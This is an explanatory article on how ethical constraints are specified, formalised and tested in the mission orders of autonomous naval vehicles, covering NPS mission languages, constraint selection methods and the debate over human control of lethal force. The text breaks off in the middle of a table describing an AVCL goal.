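# Specifying and testing ethical constraints on the missions of autonomous vehicles

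## Goals, constraints and outcomes in a robot's mission orders

An autonomous vehicle, such as a seabed survey robot, a drone, or a driverless car or ship, carries out a task without a person steering it. Before it leaves, its operator gives it mission orders, which specify what it should do, in what sequence, and what should happen when a step goes wrong. Mission orders can also limit how the vehicle does the work. For example, the aim may be to search a bay, with the limit that the vehicle must stay a kilometre away from other vessels during the search. The crews of those vessels may depend on that limit for their safety.

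Limits of this kind have proved harder to engineer than the tasks. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2018) observed in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* that robots had become much more capable, but ethical control that meets legal requirements remained elusive. These researchers belong to a group at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), a US Navy university in Monterey, California, that has worked on underwater robots for several decades. According to the group's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, the aim is for commanders to have confidence that a vehicle will do what they order and will not do what they forbid.

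In this field, a goal is a single task in the orders, such as searching an area, that has a definite end. A constraint is a condition the vehicle must meet before starting a goal and keep meeting until the goal ends. Some constraints apply to the whole mission, from launch to recovery. An ethical constraint is one adopted to protect people or property or to obey the law, rather than only to help the task succeed.

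*Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles* (Davis, Brutzman and colleagues, 2016) uses "ethical" to refer to the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement through which commanders tell their forces when and how they may use force, and the ordinary rules of safe navigation. The term does not necessarily refer to religion or morality. People, rather than the vehicle, weigh right and wrong beforehand and write the result into the orders as limits on what the vehicle may do.

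The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed the opposite approach, in which an armed machine has its own models of moral reasoning and even a counterpart to guilt. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes the necessary artificial intelligence as speculative, a judgement that reflects the technology of 2013. The paper also objects that a court can hold a person to account for what a robot did only if the robot's conduct is predictable and repeatable, and a machine that reasons from general principles may act in ways nobody expected. This objection applies however capable AI becomes. A drawback of the NPS approach is that written boundaries cover only the situations their writers thought of, and a robot with incomplete orders cannot fall back on common sense as a human crew can.

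### The search-and-sample mission

The group has used one small mission as its test case for years. An underwater vehicle searches area A, takes an environmental sample there, searches area B, meets a second underwater vehicle in area C and returns to a recovery position. The orders also state what the vehicle should do next if a goal fails, because a robot out of contact cannot get advice.

| Goal | Task | After success | After failure |
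|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to area A and search it | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2 | Take an environmental sample in area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3 | Go to area B and search it | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4 | Go to area C and meet the second vehicle | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5 | Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

The goals in this table include no conditions to protect people. Suppose a shipping lane runs along the edge of area A. The vehicle could search the whole area, find what it was looking for and report success on Goal 1 even if it had spent an hour at a depth of ten metres in the path of cargo ships. The NPS method states safety conditions separately and attaches them to the goals they govern. If keeping clear of traffic were instead part of the definition of success for Goal 1, the condition would be harder to see, and whoever writes the orders would have to remember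 to repeat it in Goal 3. Six of these separate conditions apply to the example.

| Constraint | Condition | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vehicle knows its position to within acceptable limits | Whole mission |
| 2 | All safety equipment works fully | Whole mission |
| 3 | All mission systems work | Goals 1, 2 and 3 |
| 4 | The vehicle stays at least 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes, or at least 20 metres deep | Goals 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
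| 5 | The vehicle can detect surface contacts, meaning ships and boats, within 5,000 metres | Whole mission |
| 6 | The vehicle keeps at least 1,000 metres from the surface contacts it detects | Goals 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

The slides by Davis and colleagues include a seventh constraint, a minimum depth of 20 metres during Goal 5, which a later version of the list omits. Taken literally, this constraint would prevent the vehicle from finishing Goal 5 if the goal includes surfacing at the recovery position.

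Constraint 4 lets a vehicle either keep its distance from shipping lanes or stay deep, so a vehicle 400 metres from a lane complies at a depth of 25 metres but not at 12. Constraint 6 requires distance from detected contacts at any depth. A vehicle that passes 30 metres beneath a fishing boat it has detected therefore satisfies constraint 4 but violates constraint 6. Because constraint 6 covers only detected contacts, a vehicle with a broken sonar could run close to any number of boats without violating it. Constraint 5 closes this gap by requiring a working ability to detect contacts. It also gives the vehicle time to respond, since a ship approaching at 20 knots needs about six and a half minutes to cover the 4,000 metres between the detection range and the limit.

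By the definition above, the six constraints are not equally ethical. Constraints 4 and 6 protect other people directly. Constraints 1, 2 and 5 protect them indirectly, because a vehicle that cannot determine its own position cannot determine its distance from the shipping lane. Constraint 3 mostly serves the task, and the group drops it once the searching and sampling are over. The NPS lists do not separate the kinds, and the mission diagrams refer to checking "operational and ethical constraints" together. This makes sense for the vehicle, which has to satisfy all six, but less for a commander under pressure who wants to know which constraint he may relax. Phrases such as "acceptable limits" also need numbers before any vehicle can apply them.

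The example is easy, and the group chose its underwater setting partly for that reason. Brutzman and colleagues argue in the 2013 paper that there are few moral hazards underwater compared with land or air, because most seabed structures are charted, trawlers and diving operations are easy to locate, and hardly any civilians are down there. A delivery robot on a pavement has none of these advantages. Success with this mission would show that the method can work where the dangers are few and mostly charted, but not that it works in a street.

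### Three levels of control

Where a constraint takes effect depends on how the vehicle's software is arranged. The NPS vehicles use the Rational Behavior Model, a 1993 design that is based on a submarine's crew and divides control into three levels.

The execution level corresponds to the enlisted sailors who work the rudders, diving planes and engines. Its programs run in real time, react to sensor readings and keep the vehicle at the depth and heading that another part of the software sets.

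The tactical level, modelled on the officers on watch, combines those simple actions into behaviours such as following waypoints, avoiding an obstacle, mapping with sonar, and planning and running a search. It also maintains the world model, a continuously updated record of the vehicle's position and state and of what its sensors have found nearby.

The strategic level, which corresponds to the commanding officer, holds the mission orders and selects the next goal. Its software works only with symbols, does no arithmetic and does not represent continuous time or space. The only information it receives from below is whether the current goal ended in success, failure or an exception. An exception means that the vehicle has violated a constraint or is about to.

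Suppose the vehicle is searching area A when its sonar detects a boat 3,000 metres away. The execution level keeps holding depth and heading. The tactical level adds the boat to the world model, compares the distance with the 1,000 metres in constraint 6 and, if it can, changes the search pattern to stay clear. If it cannot both stay clear and complete the search, it stops the search and reports an exception. The strategic level then looks up the next goal for that case and starts it. The 1,000-metre figure never reaches the strategic level. Brutzman and colleagues write more generally that compliance or violation first becomes apparent at the tactical level, because that is where the vehicle keeps its world model.

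The strategic level needs only an answer, which can come from the vehicle's sensors, a simulation or a person at a keyboard playing the part of the vehicle. An officer can therefore rehearse the whole mission at a desk before anyone puts a robot in the water. But this kind of rehearsal assumes that every report is true. If the world model places the boat 500 metres further away than it really is, the tactical level reports no exception, the strategic level continues as ordered, and the vehicle breaks constraint 6.

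### Conditions for human responsibility

The NPS group uses the submarine comparison to make a claim about law as well as one about software. A naval commander is accountable for the ships under his command even when he has no contact with them, and the group wants the same rule to hold for robots. Critics of armed robots doubt that it can. According to Brutzman and colleagues, these critics argue that a fully autonomous weapon leaves nobody to blame. On their account, the commander, the operator and the manufacturer cannot be criminally liable because the machine made the decision, and holding the machine itself liable would be absurd.

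The group replies that its vehicles are only semi-autonomous. If a vehicle is trailing an enemy submarine that slips into a protected marine reserve, for example, it either abandons the mission and goes home or refers the decision to a human commander, much as the captain of a crewed submarine might do. This reply holds only for problems that the orders anticipate. The vehicle detects the conflict in this example because somebody put the reserve's boundary into its orders. Radio contact is also rare under water, so going home may be the vehicle's only option.

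For a person to take responsibility for a vehicle that he can neither see nor reach, the group requires three conditions to hold together.

The operator must understand the mission well enough to satisfy himself that the vehicle will pass from each goal to the next as he intends, under all foreseeable circumstances. This is feasible for the search-and-sample mission. If one counts only success and failure, its five goals allow 18 different runs from launch to finish, and a patient officer can work through all of them in an afternoon. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) offers a practical test. An officer who reviews the orders should be able to say either that he understands and approves them or that his own team could carry them out. If he can say neither, the mission is probably ill-defined and needs more work, whoever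 will perform it.

The vehicle must execute the same description that the operator approved, with no change in its meaning. The group writes its orders in its own language, the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), and presents it as an advantage that software can convert them into the command languages of many different robots. But each conversion could introduce an error that changes the meaning of the orders, such as replacing 1,000 metres with 1,000 feet.

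Every behaviour in the orders, such as a search, must be one that people already have good reason to trust this particular vehicle to perform reliably. They must also be able to trust the vehicle to detect and report when it cannot complete a goal or is about to break a constraint. This condition also helps divide the blame when something goes wrong. If a search behaviour with a sound record turns out to be defective, an operator who relied on it can blame the manufacturer or the programmer.

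Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, think that under such conditions a single human can be made legally and morally responsible for defining the mission correctly and ethically. That responsibility covers the orders but not equipment failures, such as a sonar failing at sea, for which other people are responsible.

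### Three separate questions

An operator can meet all three conditions and still send out a dangerous vehicle. The orders might permit it to pass 50 metres from a diving boat, even though the operator understands them completely, the vehicle executes them exactly, and every behaviour in them has an excellent record. Whether mission orders are safe to use therefore depends on three questions, and we learn very little about any two of them by answering the third.

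The constraints may be wrong because a condition is missing or a number is badly chosen. Somebody may forget that local fishermen set drift nets in area B, or write 100 metres where 1,000 was needed. The orders are still readable and a robot can obey them exactly, so only people who know the waters, the law and the purpose of the mission are likely to notice the mistake.

One of the three questions is whether the orders are well formed. For example, Goal 2 might not say what to do if it fails, two goals might send the vehicle back and forth between them forever, or a constraint might require a sensor the vehicle doesn't carry. This question is the easiest of the three to answer because a computer can find such faults without any information about ships or nets.

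Checking whether a vehicle obeys its constraints requires running it, first in simulation and then in the water, and comparing what it did with what the constraints required. Reading the orders cannot reveal errors that arise during the mission. For example, the vehicle's navigation may drift by 300 metres, causing it to calculate that it is 1,100 metres from the shipping lane when the true distance is 800.

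The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) material does not always separate the question of whether a mission order contains the required constraints from the question of whether those requirements are wise. Davis and colleagues conclude that human review of a mission can go together with "formal validation of ethical correctness and completeness". A formal check can confirm that a constraint is present if someone has already declared that missions of this type need it, and NPS lists such queries among its future work. A person has to make that declaration, and the check does not test whether it is wise.

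## Deciding which constraints a mission needs

A formal check covers only the constraints it is given, so a planner starts by listing candidates. For a naval mission, some come from the law of armed conflict, which rests on four principles: military necessity, distinction between fighters and civilians, proportionality, and the prevention of unnecessary suffering. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law. A commander may forbid firing inside a harbour even where the law would allow it. The international collision regulations require, for instance, that a power-driven vessel give way to another crossing from its starboard side. Safety rules add limits such as how close a drone may fly to a helicopter. People the mission may affect know things that no rulebook contains, such as where local boats are setting their nets this month.

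The planner also has to determine which law applies. Force against pirates outside an armed conflict normally falls under law-enforcement standards, which treat killing as a last resort. Constraints copied from a wartime mission would therefore permit too much force.

Most of these rules were written for people. The collision regulations require a "safe speed" and rely on a mariner to judge what that is in fog or heavy traffic. A planner needs a procedure for turning such rules into conditions that a vehicle can check.

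### Drawing up the list

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes one procedure for working with these "SLEEC" norms. The first two of its five stages produce the candidate rules. Engineers start by listing what the robot can sense and do. Some capabilities create a concern, as a camera does for privacy. Others are needed to meet an obligation. For example, a robot that can tell when a patient is unwell also needs a way to call for help.

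A group then picks the principles that matter for this robot. The group should include ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users. For each principle, they look for a proxy, which is something the robot can observe or do that stands in for it, and match the proxy to a capability on the engineers' list. They write a rule only after this step, with a trigger, a response and any exceptions.

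The researchers' example is a prototype care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One of the principles is respect for the user's autonomy, and the group uses the user's assent to a call for emergency support as a proxy for it. The resulting rule required the robot to call within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, unless that person did not assent. But an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never have called for the people who most needed it. The corrected rule blocks the call only when the person is responsive and does not assent. To follow it, the robot needs the added ability to ask whether the person is okay and recognise an answer.

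The same steps work for the search-and-sample mission. The principle is to avoid harming other people at sea, the proxy is distance from the vessels that the sonar detects, and the rule is constraint 6, which keeps the vehicle 1,000 metres from them. If the planner shows this rule to local fishermen, they may point out that a drift net can hang a long way from the boat that set it and that the sonar may miss the net. The planner must then add a forbidden area to the orders, fit a better sensor or give up searching area B. Calinescu and colleagues regard stopping the project as the proper result if the group cannot find a stable combination of capabilities and rules, or if its members cannot agree.

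Knowing when the list is complete is harder. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses an iterative process of the same kind, in which experts and stakeholders review the first rules and add exceptions or further rules. The process ends when the rules no longer conflict and address every concern the participants have identified. A group without a fisherman would miss the problem with nets and finish sooner. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell when a set of rules is sufficient, and they list formal stopping criteria among the open problems.

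A checklist of concerns other people have raised gives some protection against a badly chosen group. The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a federally funded research centre that works for the US Navy, compiled one for autonomous systems (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen 2021, *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*). Its analysts extracted 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, including military targeting doctrine, national AI strategies, material on self-driving cars and publications by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. They removed duplicates, concerns that autonomy does not introduce, and concerns that are neither legal nor ethical. This left 565 questions under 13 headings, such as command and control, protected persons and objects, and the duration and geographic extent of the mission.

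Each question can become a requirement. For example, "Can the system recognise a Red Cross?" becomes "The system shall recognise a Red Cross", which a buyer can put in a contract and test. CNA does not expect every question to become a requirement. A commander may ask, for instance, whether the vehicle can report malfunctions to its operator. If the enemy may be able to cut the link, the commander can reduce that risk or knowingly accept it. CNA also chose not to rank the questions by how often a concern came up. Only two of the documents mentioned the ability to recognise an act of surrender, which is plainly important in many operations.

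The analysts also deleted concerns that nobody could measure, test or act on. This makes sense for a contract, but a planner who relied on the checklist alone would get no reminder of them. A testable requirement can also be narrower than the duty behind it. For example, a vehicle that recognises every Red Cross emblem might still fire on a hospital tent without one.

Neither method has much evidence behind it yet. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate theirs with a single care robot, and Stumborg and colleagues asked defence specialists to comment on their list. Neither exercise shows how many necessary constraints a planning team would still miss. It may be worth using both methods, because a team is likely to miss different constraints with each. In the SLEEC process, participants examine one robot closely, but the results depend on who takes part. The CNA list draws on many authors, none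 of whom had this particular mission in mind.

### Four naval missions

The NPS group has worked out four missions in which a robot has to help people or may have to use force. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes them in order of difficulty, and *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) charts them goal by goal. The table gives the safer version of the decoy mission.

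| Mission | What the vehicle may do by itself | What a person decides | If contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Go to the sailor's last known position, search, mark the spot, keep watch | Whether the vehicle must stand off, and whether to steer it by hand | No separate branch; after an unexpected problem the vehicle halts and awaits orders |
| Lifeboat tracking | Travel beyond the horizon, find the lifeboat, stay near it, send reports | Changes of task, and release when another vehicle takes over | The vehicle follows preset instructions; if it has also lost the lifeboat, it appears to head for recovery |
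| Pirate attack | Find and follow the merchant ship, photograph nearby vessels, propose a classification for each | Whether the classifications are right, when to warn, whether to use lethal force | During the approach, the vehicle appears to head for recovery; later phases have only preset time-outs |
| Hospital-ship decoy | Detect threatening signals, move towards them, classify their source, search for intruders | Whether the classification is right, and whether to attack | Permission cannot arrive, so the vehicles should hold fire |

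In the sailor-overboard mission, the main ethical constraint is to keep out of the rescuers' way. The crew follow their usual emergency procedure, and several drones and robot boats may join in at the same time, so the vehicles must also avoid one another. An early chart has an unresolved question about whether a person or an automatic system should launch the drone. An automatic launch saves time, but it could put a drone in the path of a rescue helicopter.

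The lifeboat mission takes place out of sight of the ship, where the radio link may be intermittent, so the commander has to choose the vehicle's default behaviour in advance. Unusually, the charts allow a vehicle that is low on fuel to land on the lifeboat, attach itself to it or drift nearby, and act as a beacon while its power lasts. Survey vehicles commonly have to keep enough fuel in reserve to get home. Copying that constraint into these orders would require the vehicle to leave the people in the lifeboat when its fuel ran low.

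In the pirate mission, an armed vehicle goes to help a merchant ship that pirates in small boats are trying to seize. It follows the ship from outside small-arms range, then moves closer to photograph the boats. A person must confirm which vessels are hostile. The vehicle warns the pirates by loudspeaker, siren, flashing light, smoke and radio, and may then fire a warning shot and attack. The attack goal has the constraint that the use of lethal force "is still authorized".

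If the commander authorises force and the link fails four minutes later, the vehicle receives nothing to cancel the permission. Unless the permission has an expiry time, the vehicle may still treat it as valid an hour later. Silence doesn't show that the link has failed, because the ship may be keeping radio silence on purpose, as a note on the charts points out. This mission needs both permission periods and time-outs for delegated authority, which Brutzman and colleagues mention among the ways to write rules of engagement into orders.

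The CNA checklist also reveals that Brutzman and McGhee include no branch for pirates who surrender, only for those who retreat or attack. A crew that has stopped its boat and raised its hands is doing neither. The planner could add surrender as a reason to cease fire, but the vehicle, or a person watching through its camera, would have to be able to recognise it.

### The decoy in two versions

In the hospital-ship mission, opponents try to trick a swarm of armed robots guarding a harbour or anchorage into attacking a hospital ship. They slip aboard the ship, attach transmitters that imitate a warship's signals, leave, and then switch the transmitters on.

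In one version, the robots sense, decide and act. The signals exceed a preset threshold, and the swarm closes in and attacks, damaging or sinking the hospital ship. Brutzman and colleagues call this outcome a war crime. In the other version, the robots follow the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of combat decisions devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. In the extra "orient" step, they compare the detected signals with other evidence and classify the source as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. They then ask a person to confirm the counterattack. The person refuses, the defending forces go on alert and the robots search for the intruders.

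This comparison is between two designs on paper. Its designers drew the outcomes into the charts, including the successful classification and the officer's refusal to approve the attack. A classifier that reported "foe" with high confidence might have led a hurried officer to approve it. The safer design also adds both a classification step and a human check, so the comparison does not show which of them saves the ship, or whether either would do so alone.

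Caution also carries risks. Brutzman and colleagues recall the attack on the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in 2000, when suicide bombers approached in a small boat disguised as harmless and the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response. If a swarm must wait for permission to fire, an enemy who can jam the radio link can stop it from firing at all, which is simpler than using a decoy.

### How exactly a constraint can be stated

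Planners can state constraints on zones and times more exactly than any others. "Stay outside this boundary until 18:00" needs only coordinates and a clock, and two people who read it will agree on what it means. The vehicle may still misjudge its position, but that is a navigation problem.

To be safe, a permission has to specify who may give it, which action and target it covers, when it ends, and what the vehicle should do if nobody answers. If a person on the floor doesn't answer, the care robot has to call for help, but if the commander doesn't answer, the armed vehicle has to hold fire. The planner must decide for each permission whether wrongly acting or wrongly holding back would be worse.

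A constraint that relies on a classification such as "neutral vessel" is hard to apply because the vehicle can act only on its own classification. It can obey "never attack a neutral vessel" only in the form "never attack a vessel that its sensors and software have classified as neutral". The two differ whenever the classification is wrong, and an opponent may be trying to make it wrong, as the decoy mission shows. The planner also has to specify how much evidence is enough to classify a vessel and what to do about one that remains unknown.

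Judgements are the hardest to state. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. No sensor measures either quantity, and people who agree on both may still disagree about what is excessive. The policy debate about autonomous weapons has the same difficulty. US Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", while some other governments and advocacy groups demand "meaningful human control". Stumborg and colleagues decline to take sides, partly because nobody can measure whether judgement is appropriate or control is meaningful.

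A planner can replace a judgement with a numerical rule, such as "do not fire within 500 metres of a civilian vessel". Anyone can test this rule, but it would be useless in the pirate mission, where the pirates are right beside the ship the vehicle is there to protect. It would also not prevent an unjustified attack at 600 metres.

The NPS missions mostly turn the judgement into a permission check instead. A person weighs the harm against the advantage, and the vehicle checks that the person gave permission. Someone who can make the judgement still makes it, but the vehicle doesn't receive most of what went into it. Suppose that at 14:00 the commander studies photographs of two pirate boats closing on the merchant ship. He considers the danger to its crew, the chance of hitting them by mistake and the lack of other help, and he authorises an attack. The vehicle receives only his authorisation.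 At 14:06 the pirates force two of the crew into one of their boats. The commander would withdraw his authorisation if he could see this, but he can't, so the vehicle's constraint that lethal force is still authorised remains satisfied.

The planner can recover part of what was lost by turning some of the commander's reasons into conditions on the permission. The permission could cover only the two boats in the photographs, last five minutes, and lapse if a boat turns away or the vehicle loses sight of it. A vehicle can check each of these conditions because each is a zone, a time or a classification. None of them covers the hostages. Covering them would require somebody to have thought of hostages beforehand and a camera that can tell a captive from a pirate.

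The check also depends on what the person sees. A commander who receives a blurred photograph labelled "foe" may do little more than repeat the machine's classification, and the record will show only that he approved the attack. If the purpose is to preserve human judgement, the planner should specify what evidence must accompany the request and how long the person has to examine it.

### The dispute over lethal force

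Some critics think that no constraints would make it right to let a machine choose whom to kill. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that using a truly autonomous weapon would be wrong, because its programmers could not foresee its choices and its commander did not make them.

The philosopher George Lucas, who taught at NPS, responds to this objection by proposing a set of principles in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (Lucas, 2013). He accepts that a machine cannot commit a war crime or be held responsible for one, but he thinks existing law can hold the people involved accountable. If designers and manufacturers took proper care and the system still malfunctioned, product liability law would provide compensation. If they ignored the risks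 or falsified the tests, they could be prosecuted for criminal negligence or even war crimes.

This does not fully answer Sparrow. If everyone took proper care and the weapon killed a boatload of fishermen anyway, their families would receive money and nobody would be guilty. But the same is true when a well-made missile fails and hits the wrong building, and few people conclude that all missiles are impermissible. The disagreement is therefore about whether an autonomous weapon's choice of the wrong target is more like a mechanical failure or a decision. Sparrow's argument is strongest for a system whose choices its makers cannot predict and weakest for one that follows a short list of approved goals.

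Arkin has proposed software that would block attacks that break coded rules. He argues that soldiers also kill civilians, sometimes out of fear or anger, and that a machine that did so less often would save lives. Lucas developed this argument into the "modified Arkin test". Under this test, an autonomous system may lawfully replace people if it demonstrably obeys the law and the rules of engagement at least as reliably as they do in similar circumstances. If it would also reduce the risk to one's own forces and improve compliance, using it is a moral duty.

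The test is difficult to pass honestly. Lucas himself requires numerical benchmarks of human performance before testing begins, and for many tasks somebody would first have to produce them, for example by measuring how often a tired crew mistakes a hospital ship for a warship. The machine's performance is also hard to establish. Stumborg and colleagues point out that a system whose behaviour can vary from run to run has a practically infinite number of configurations, so testers cannot try every one in every scenario. An enemy will look for the cases that the testers missed, so a low average error rate offers less assurance in war than in a factory. Arkin's defenders can fairly answer that nobody tests human crews exhaustively either, and that the enemy tries to deceive them as well.

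The NPS group and Lucas want to constrain the machine and keep people liable. Lucas writes that unmanned systems need to be safe and reliable and to operate within the law, but that we neither want nor need them to be ethical. Another of his principles forbids leaving the decision to attack with lethal force solely to a machine without human oversight. He credits the idea to Peter Asaro, one of the leading advocates of a ban, so on this point Lucas and the advocates of a ban are closer than their conclusions suggest. The NPS missions apply the principle by making target confirmation and permission to fire separate steps.

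Supporters of Arkin can object that the human check may make outcomes worse. If a machine had passed the test by a wide margin, an officer who overruled it would sometimes save a hospital ship but at other times cause a death the machine would have prevented. Lucas's principles would then seem to require people to use the machine for its reliability while forbidding them to rely on it alone. He does not say how much human intervention is worth the errors it adds.

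Brutzman and colleagues allow a person to authorise lethal force either in real time or in advance, and Sparrow's supporters can also object to advance authorisation. An officer who approves a strike the evening before, rather than while watching the boats, is relying on a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, he has accepted responsibility for a killing whose circumstances he never saw, and his position begins to resemble that of the commander in Sparrow's argument. Advance permission is easiest to defend where the planner can limit it tightly, for example to a closed area, a short period and a target that is hard to mistake. Where the planner cannot do that, the orders should require the vehicle to request permission again before it fires and to hold fire if no answer comes.

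## Writing goals and constraints in a mission language

After the planner chooses the constraints, someone has to write them together with the goals in a form that an officer can read and a vehicle can execute. The NPS group builds its orders in stages.

### From a task list to three outcomes

The search-and-sample mission starts as a list of five tasks. A ship's crew can work from this list, doing one task after another until none remain. The list has no instructions for what to do if a task fails, which a crew can decide using their own judgement but a robot cannot.

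The next version therefore adds the branches for success and failure. In *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012) wrote these orders in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. Goal 1 has two rules. The first issues the command "Search Area A", asks whether the search succeeded and, if so, moves to Goal 2. If not, Prolog abandons that rule and tries the second, which moves to Goal 3.

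Spelling out the branches, which the list did not do, showed that if the vehicle fails to get a sample in area A, it goes home without searching area B. Brutzman and colleagues asked whether this was a mistake in the original orders, since it might be better to carry on. They decided that only a higher authority could answer.

They then added two lines about ethics. If the vehicle cannot search area A ethically, it goes to Goal 4. If it cannot carry out Goal 3, 4 or 5 ethically, it aborts the mission. Neither line defines "ethical", so a person at a keyboard or the vehicle's own software needs a definition from elsewhere to judge whether a goal can be carried out ethically. The six constraints in the later version supply most of that definition.

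With only two outcomes, a vehicle that stops a search to avoid breaking a constraint has to report failure. After Goal 1 fails, the vehicle goes to area B and starts searching again, which makes sense if it has covered area A and found nothing. But if it stopped because it no longer knew its position accurately enough to satisfy constraint 1, it would begin another search with the same bad navigation.

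The later orders add the exception as a separate outcome. An exception during Goal 1 sends the vehicle to Goal 4, skipping both the sampling and the search of area B. An exception during Goal 4 sends it to Goal 5, and one during Goal 5 aborts the mission. The extra outcome adds no expressive power, since two consecutive yes-or-no questions can express the same thing. It is useful because the planner has to decide, for each goal, what the vehicle should do when a constraint interferes with that goal.

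Having separate branches does not ensure that each leads to a sensible next step. Constraint 1 covers the whole mission, so a vehicle that has lost its position in area A still violates it when Goal 4 begins. Goals 4 and 5 then each end in an exception, and the mission aborts. One of the group's rehearsals took this path, with three exceptions in a row followed by "Mission Abort!" The orders do not define what an aborted vehicle physically does, so it might surface, drift or settle on the bottom. Surfacing clear of traffic for a satellite fix could restore its position, but no branch leads to that, so a careful planner would add a goal for it.

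Another weakness is that all the constraints on a goal share a single exception branch. A vehicle whose safety equipment has failed should probably go home, while one that has met a fishing boat could wait twenty minutes for it to leave. Instead, both vehicles report an exception and go to Goal 4.

### Exceptions that mean "wait for orders"

The naval missions that Brutzman and colleagues presented in 2020 use the exception more loosely. *SailorOverboard.xml* (Brutzman, 2019), which contains the sailor-overboard orders, describes the final exception state as an "unexpected problem", in which the drone is to halt and await further orders. The drone enters this state if an exception occurs during the launch or the return. If an exception occurs while it is looking for the sailor or watching him, it goes to the recovery point instead. The Naval Postgraduate School charts of these missions also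 include a step in which the vehicle reports an issue and waits for instructions.

Waiting is often the right response, particularly near a ship whose officers can reply. But "exception" now covers a threatened constraint, an unexpected mechanical problem and a situation nobody planned for, so an investigator who reads it in a mission log can no longer conclude that the vehicle was about to break a constraint. The response can also be wrong. If the drone has to make way for a rescue helicopter, the exception ends the watch and sends the drone home, although it could have kept its camera on the sailor from 500 metres away.

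The group's documentation blurs the distinction further. The Naval Postgraduate School's *element Goal*, a reference page for the mission language AVCL, gives the same explanation for the exception field as for the failure field, which is that it names the goal to pursue if this one "is not successful". Waiting does not need to share a field with constraint violations. The older AVCL 2.0, documented in the Naval Postgraduate School's *complexType agendaGoalElementType*, had no exception branch but included a separate "alert" setting that sends a vehicle to its operating area and makes it wait there.

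A planner could restore the meaning by requiring a reason with every exception, such as "constraint 6" or "unknown fault". The strategic level could then choose between waiting and going home, but the officer would have more branches to read and approve.

### The Mission Execution Automaton

The NPS group defines the execution of such orders mathematically, as a Mission Execution Automaton (MEA). An automaton in this sense is a machine that is always in exactly one of a finite number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. The definition has eight parts:

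M = (Q, Γi, Γr, b, δ, γ, q0, F)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the search-and-sample mission |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The states | Goals 1 to 5, "mission complete" and "mission aborted" |
| q0 | The state in which the mission starts | Goal 1 |
| F | The final states | "Mission complete" and "mission aborted" |
| Γi | The calls that start a behaviour at the tactical level | Search A, sample A, search B, meet in C, return |
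| Γr | The responses that can come back | Success, failure, exception |
| b | A blank call, which starts nothing | The call for the two final states |
| γ: Q → Γi | The function that gives the call for each state | γ(Goal 1) = search A |
| δ: (Q \ F) × Γr → Q | The transition function, which gives the next state from the present one and the response | δ(Goal 1, failure) = Goal 3 |

To include constraints, the group adds a set C of constraints and a function τ that maps each state to the subset of C that applies to it. For example, τ assigns all six constraints to Goal 1 but only 1, 2 and 5 to Goal 5. The call to the tactical level must then include the constraints, so the vehicle receives "search A, subject to constraints 1 to 6" rather than "search A".

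Suppose a fishing boat anchors in the middle of area A and the vehicle cannot search around it. The run goes as follows.

| State | Call | Constraints in force | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Search A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Exception | Goal 4 |
| Goal 4 | Meet in C | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | Success | Goal 5 |
| Goal 5 | Return | 1, 2, 5 | Success | Mission complete |

The mission ends as "complete" even though the vehicle has abandoned one search, skipped the other and taken no sample, because in these orders "complete" means only that the vehicle reached its recovery position. The strategic level records only one exception and two successes, with no mention of a boat, so the operator also needs the tactical level's log to find out what happened.

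The definition allows any finite set of responses, so the limit of three is the group's choice. A version with separate responses for "contact too close" and "equipment failed" would still be an MEA. But with six kinds of exception instead of one, each goal could have eight successors, and an officer could no longer check the orders in an afternoon.

The Mission Execution Engine, the program that runs the automaton, is separate from the orders. It took 14 lines of Prolog, five of them for communicating with the person at the keyboard, and the orders for this mission took another 28. The group has also built versions in Lisp, Java and Python. The same engine can run new missions with new orders, so people only need to test it once.

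The group compares this arrangement with a universal Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a programmable computer. The external agent, a robot or a person, takes the place of the machine's tape. The comparison shows that the model is very general, but generality is of little use to a commander. The group gives up most of it by banning loops from mission orders, so that every mission ends and a person can rehearse every path.

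A goal can still contain loops. If area A has uncharted obstacles, for example, the tactical level can search it cell by cell, moving to an unexplored cell, looking, and backing up when there is nowhere new to go. Nobody can test that procedure on every possible seabed, but the group accepts this because the orders already specify what to do if the search fails. A clock at the tactical level stops a search that runs too long and reports failure. Every constraint on Goal 1 still applies to each step within it.

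### An AVCL goal field by field

AVCL stores the orders as XML, a text format in which labelled elements contain values and other elements. Goal 2 of *SailorOverboard.xml* sends a drone to where the crew last saw the sailor.

| Field | Value in the file | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| id | Goal2 | Lets other goals refer to this one |
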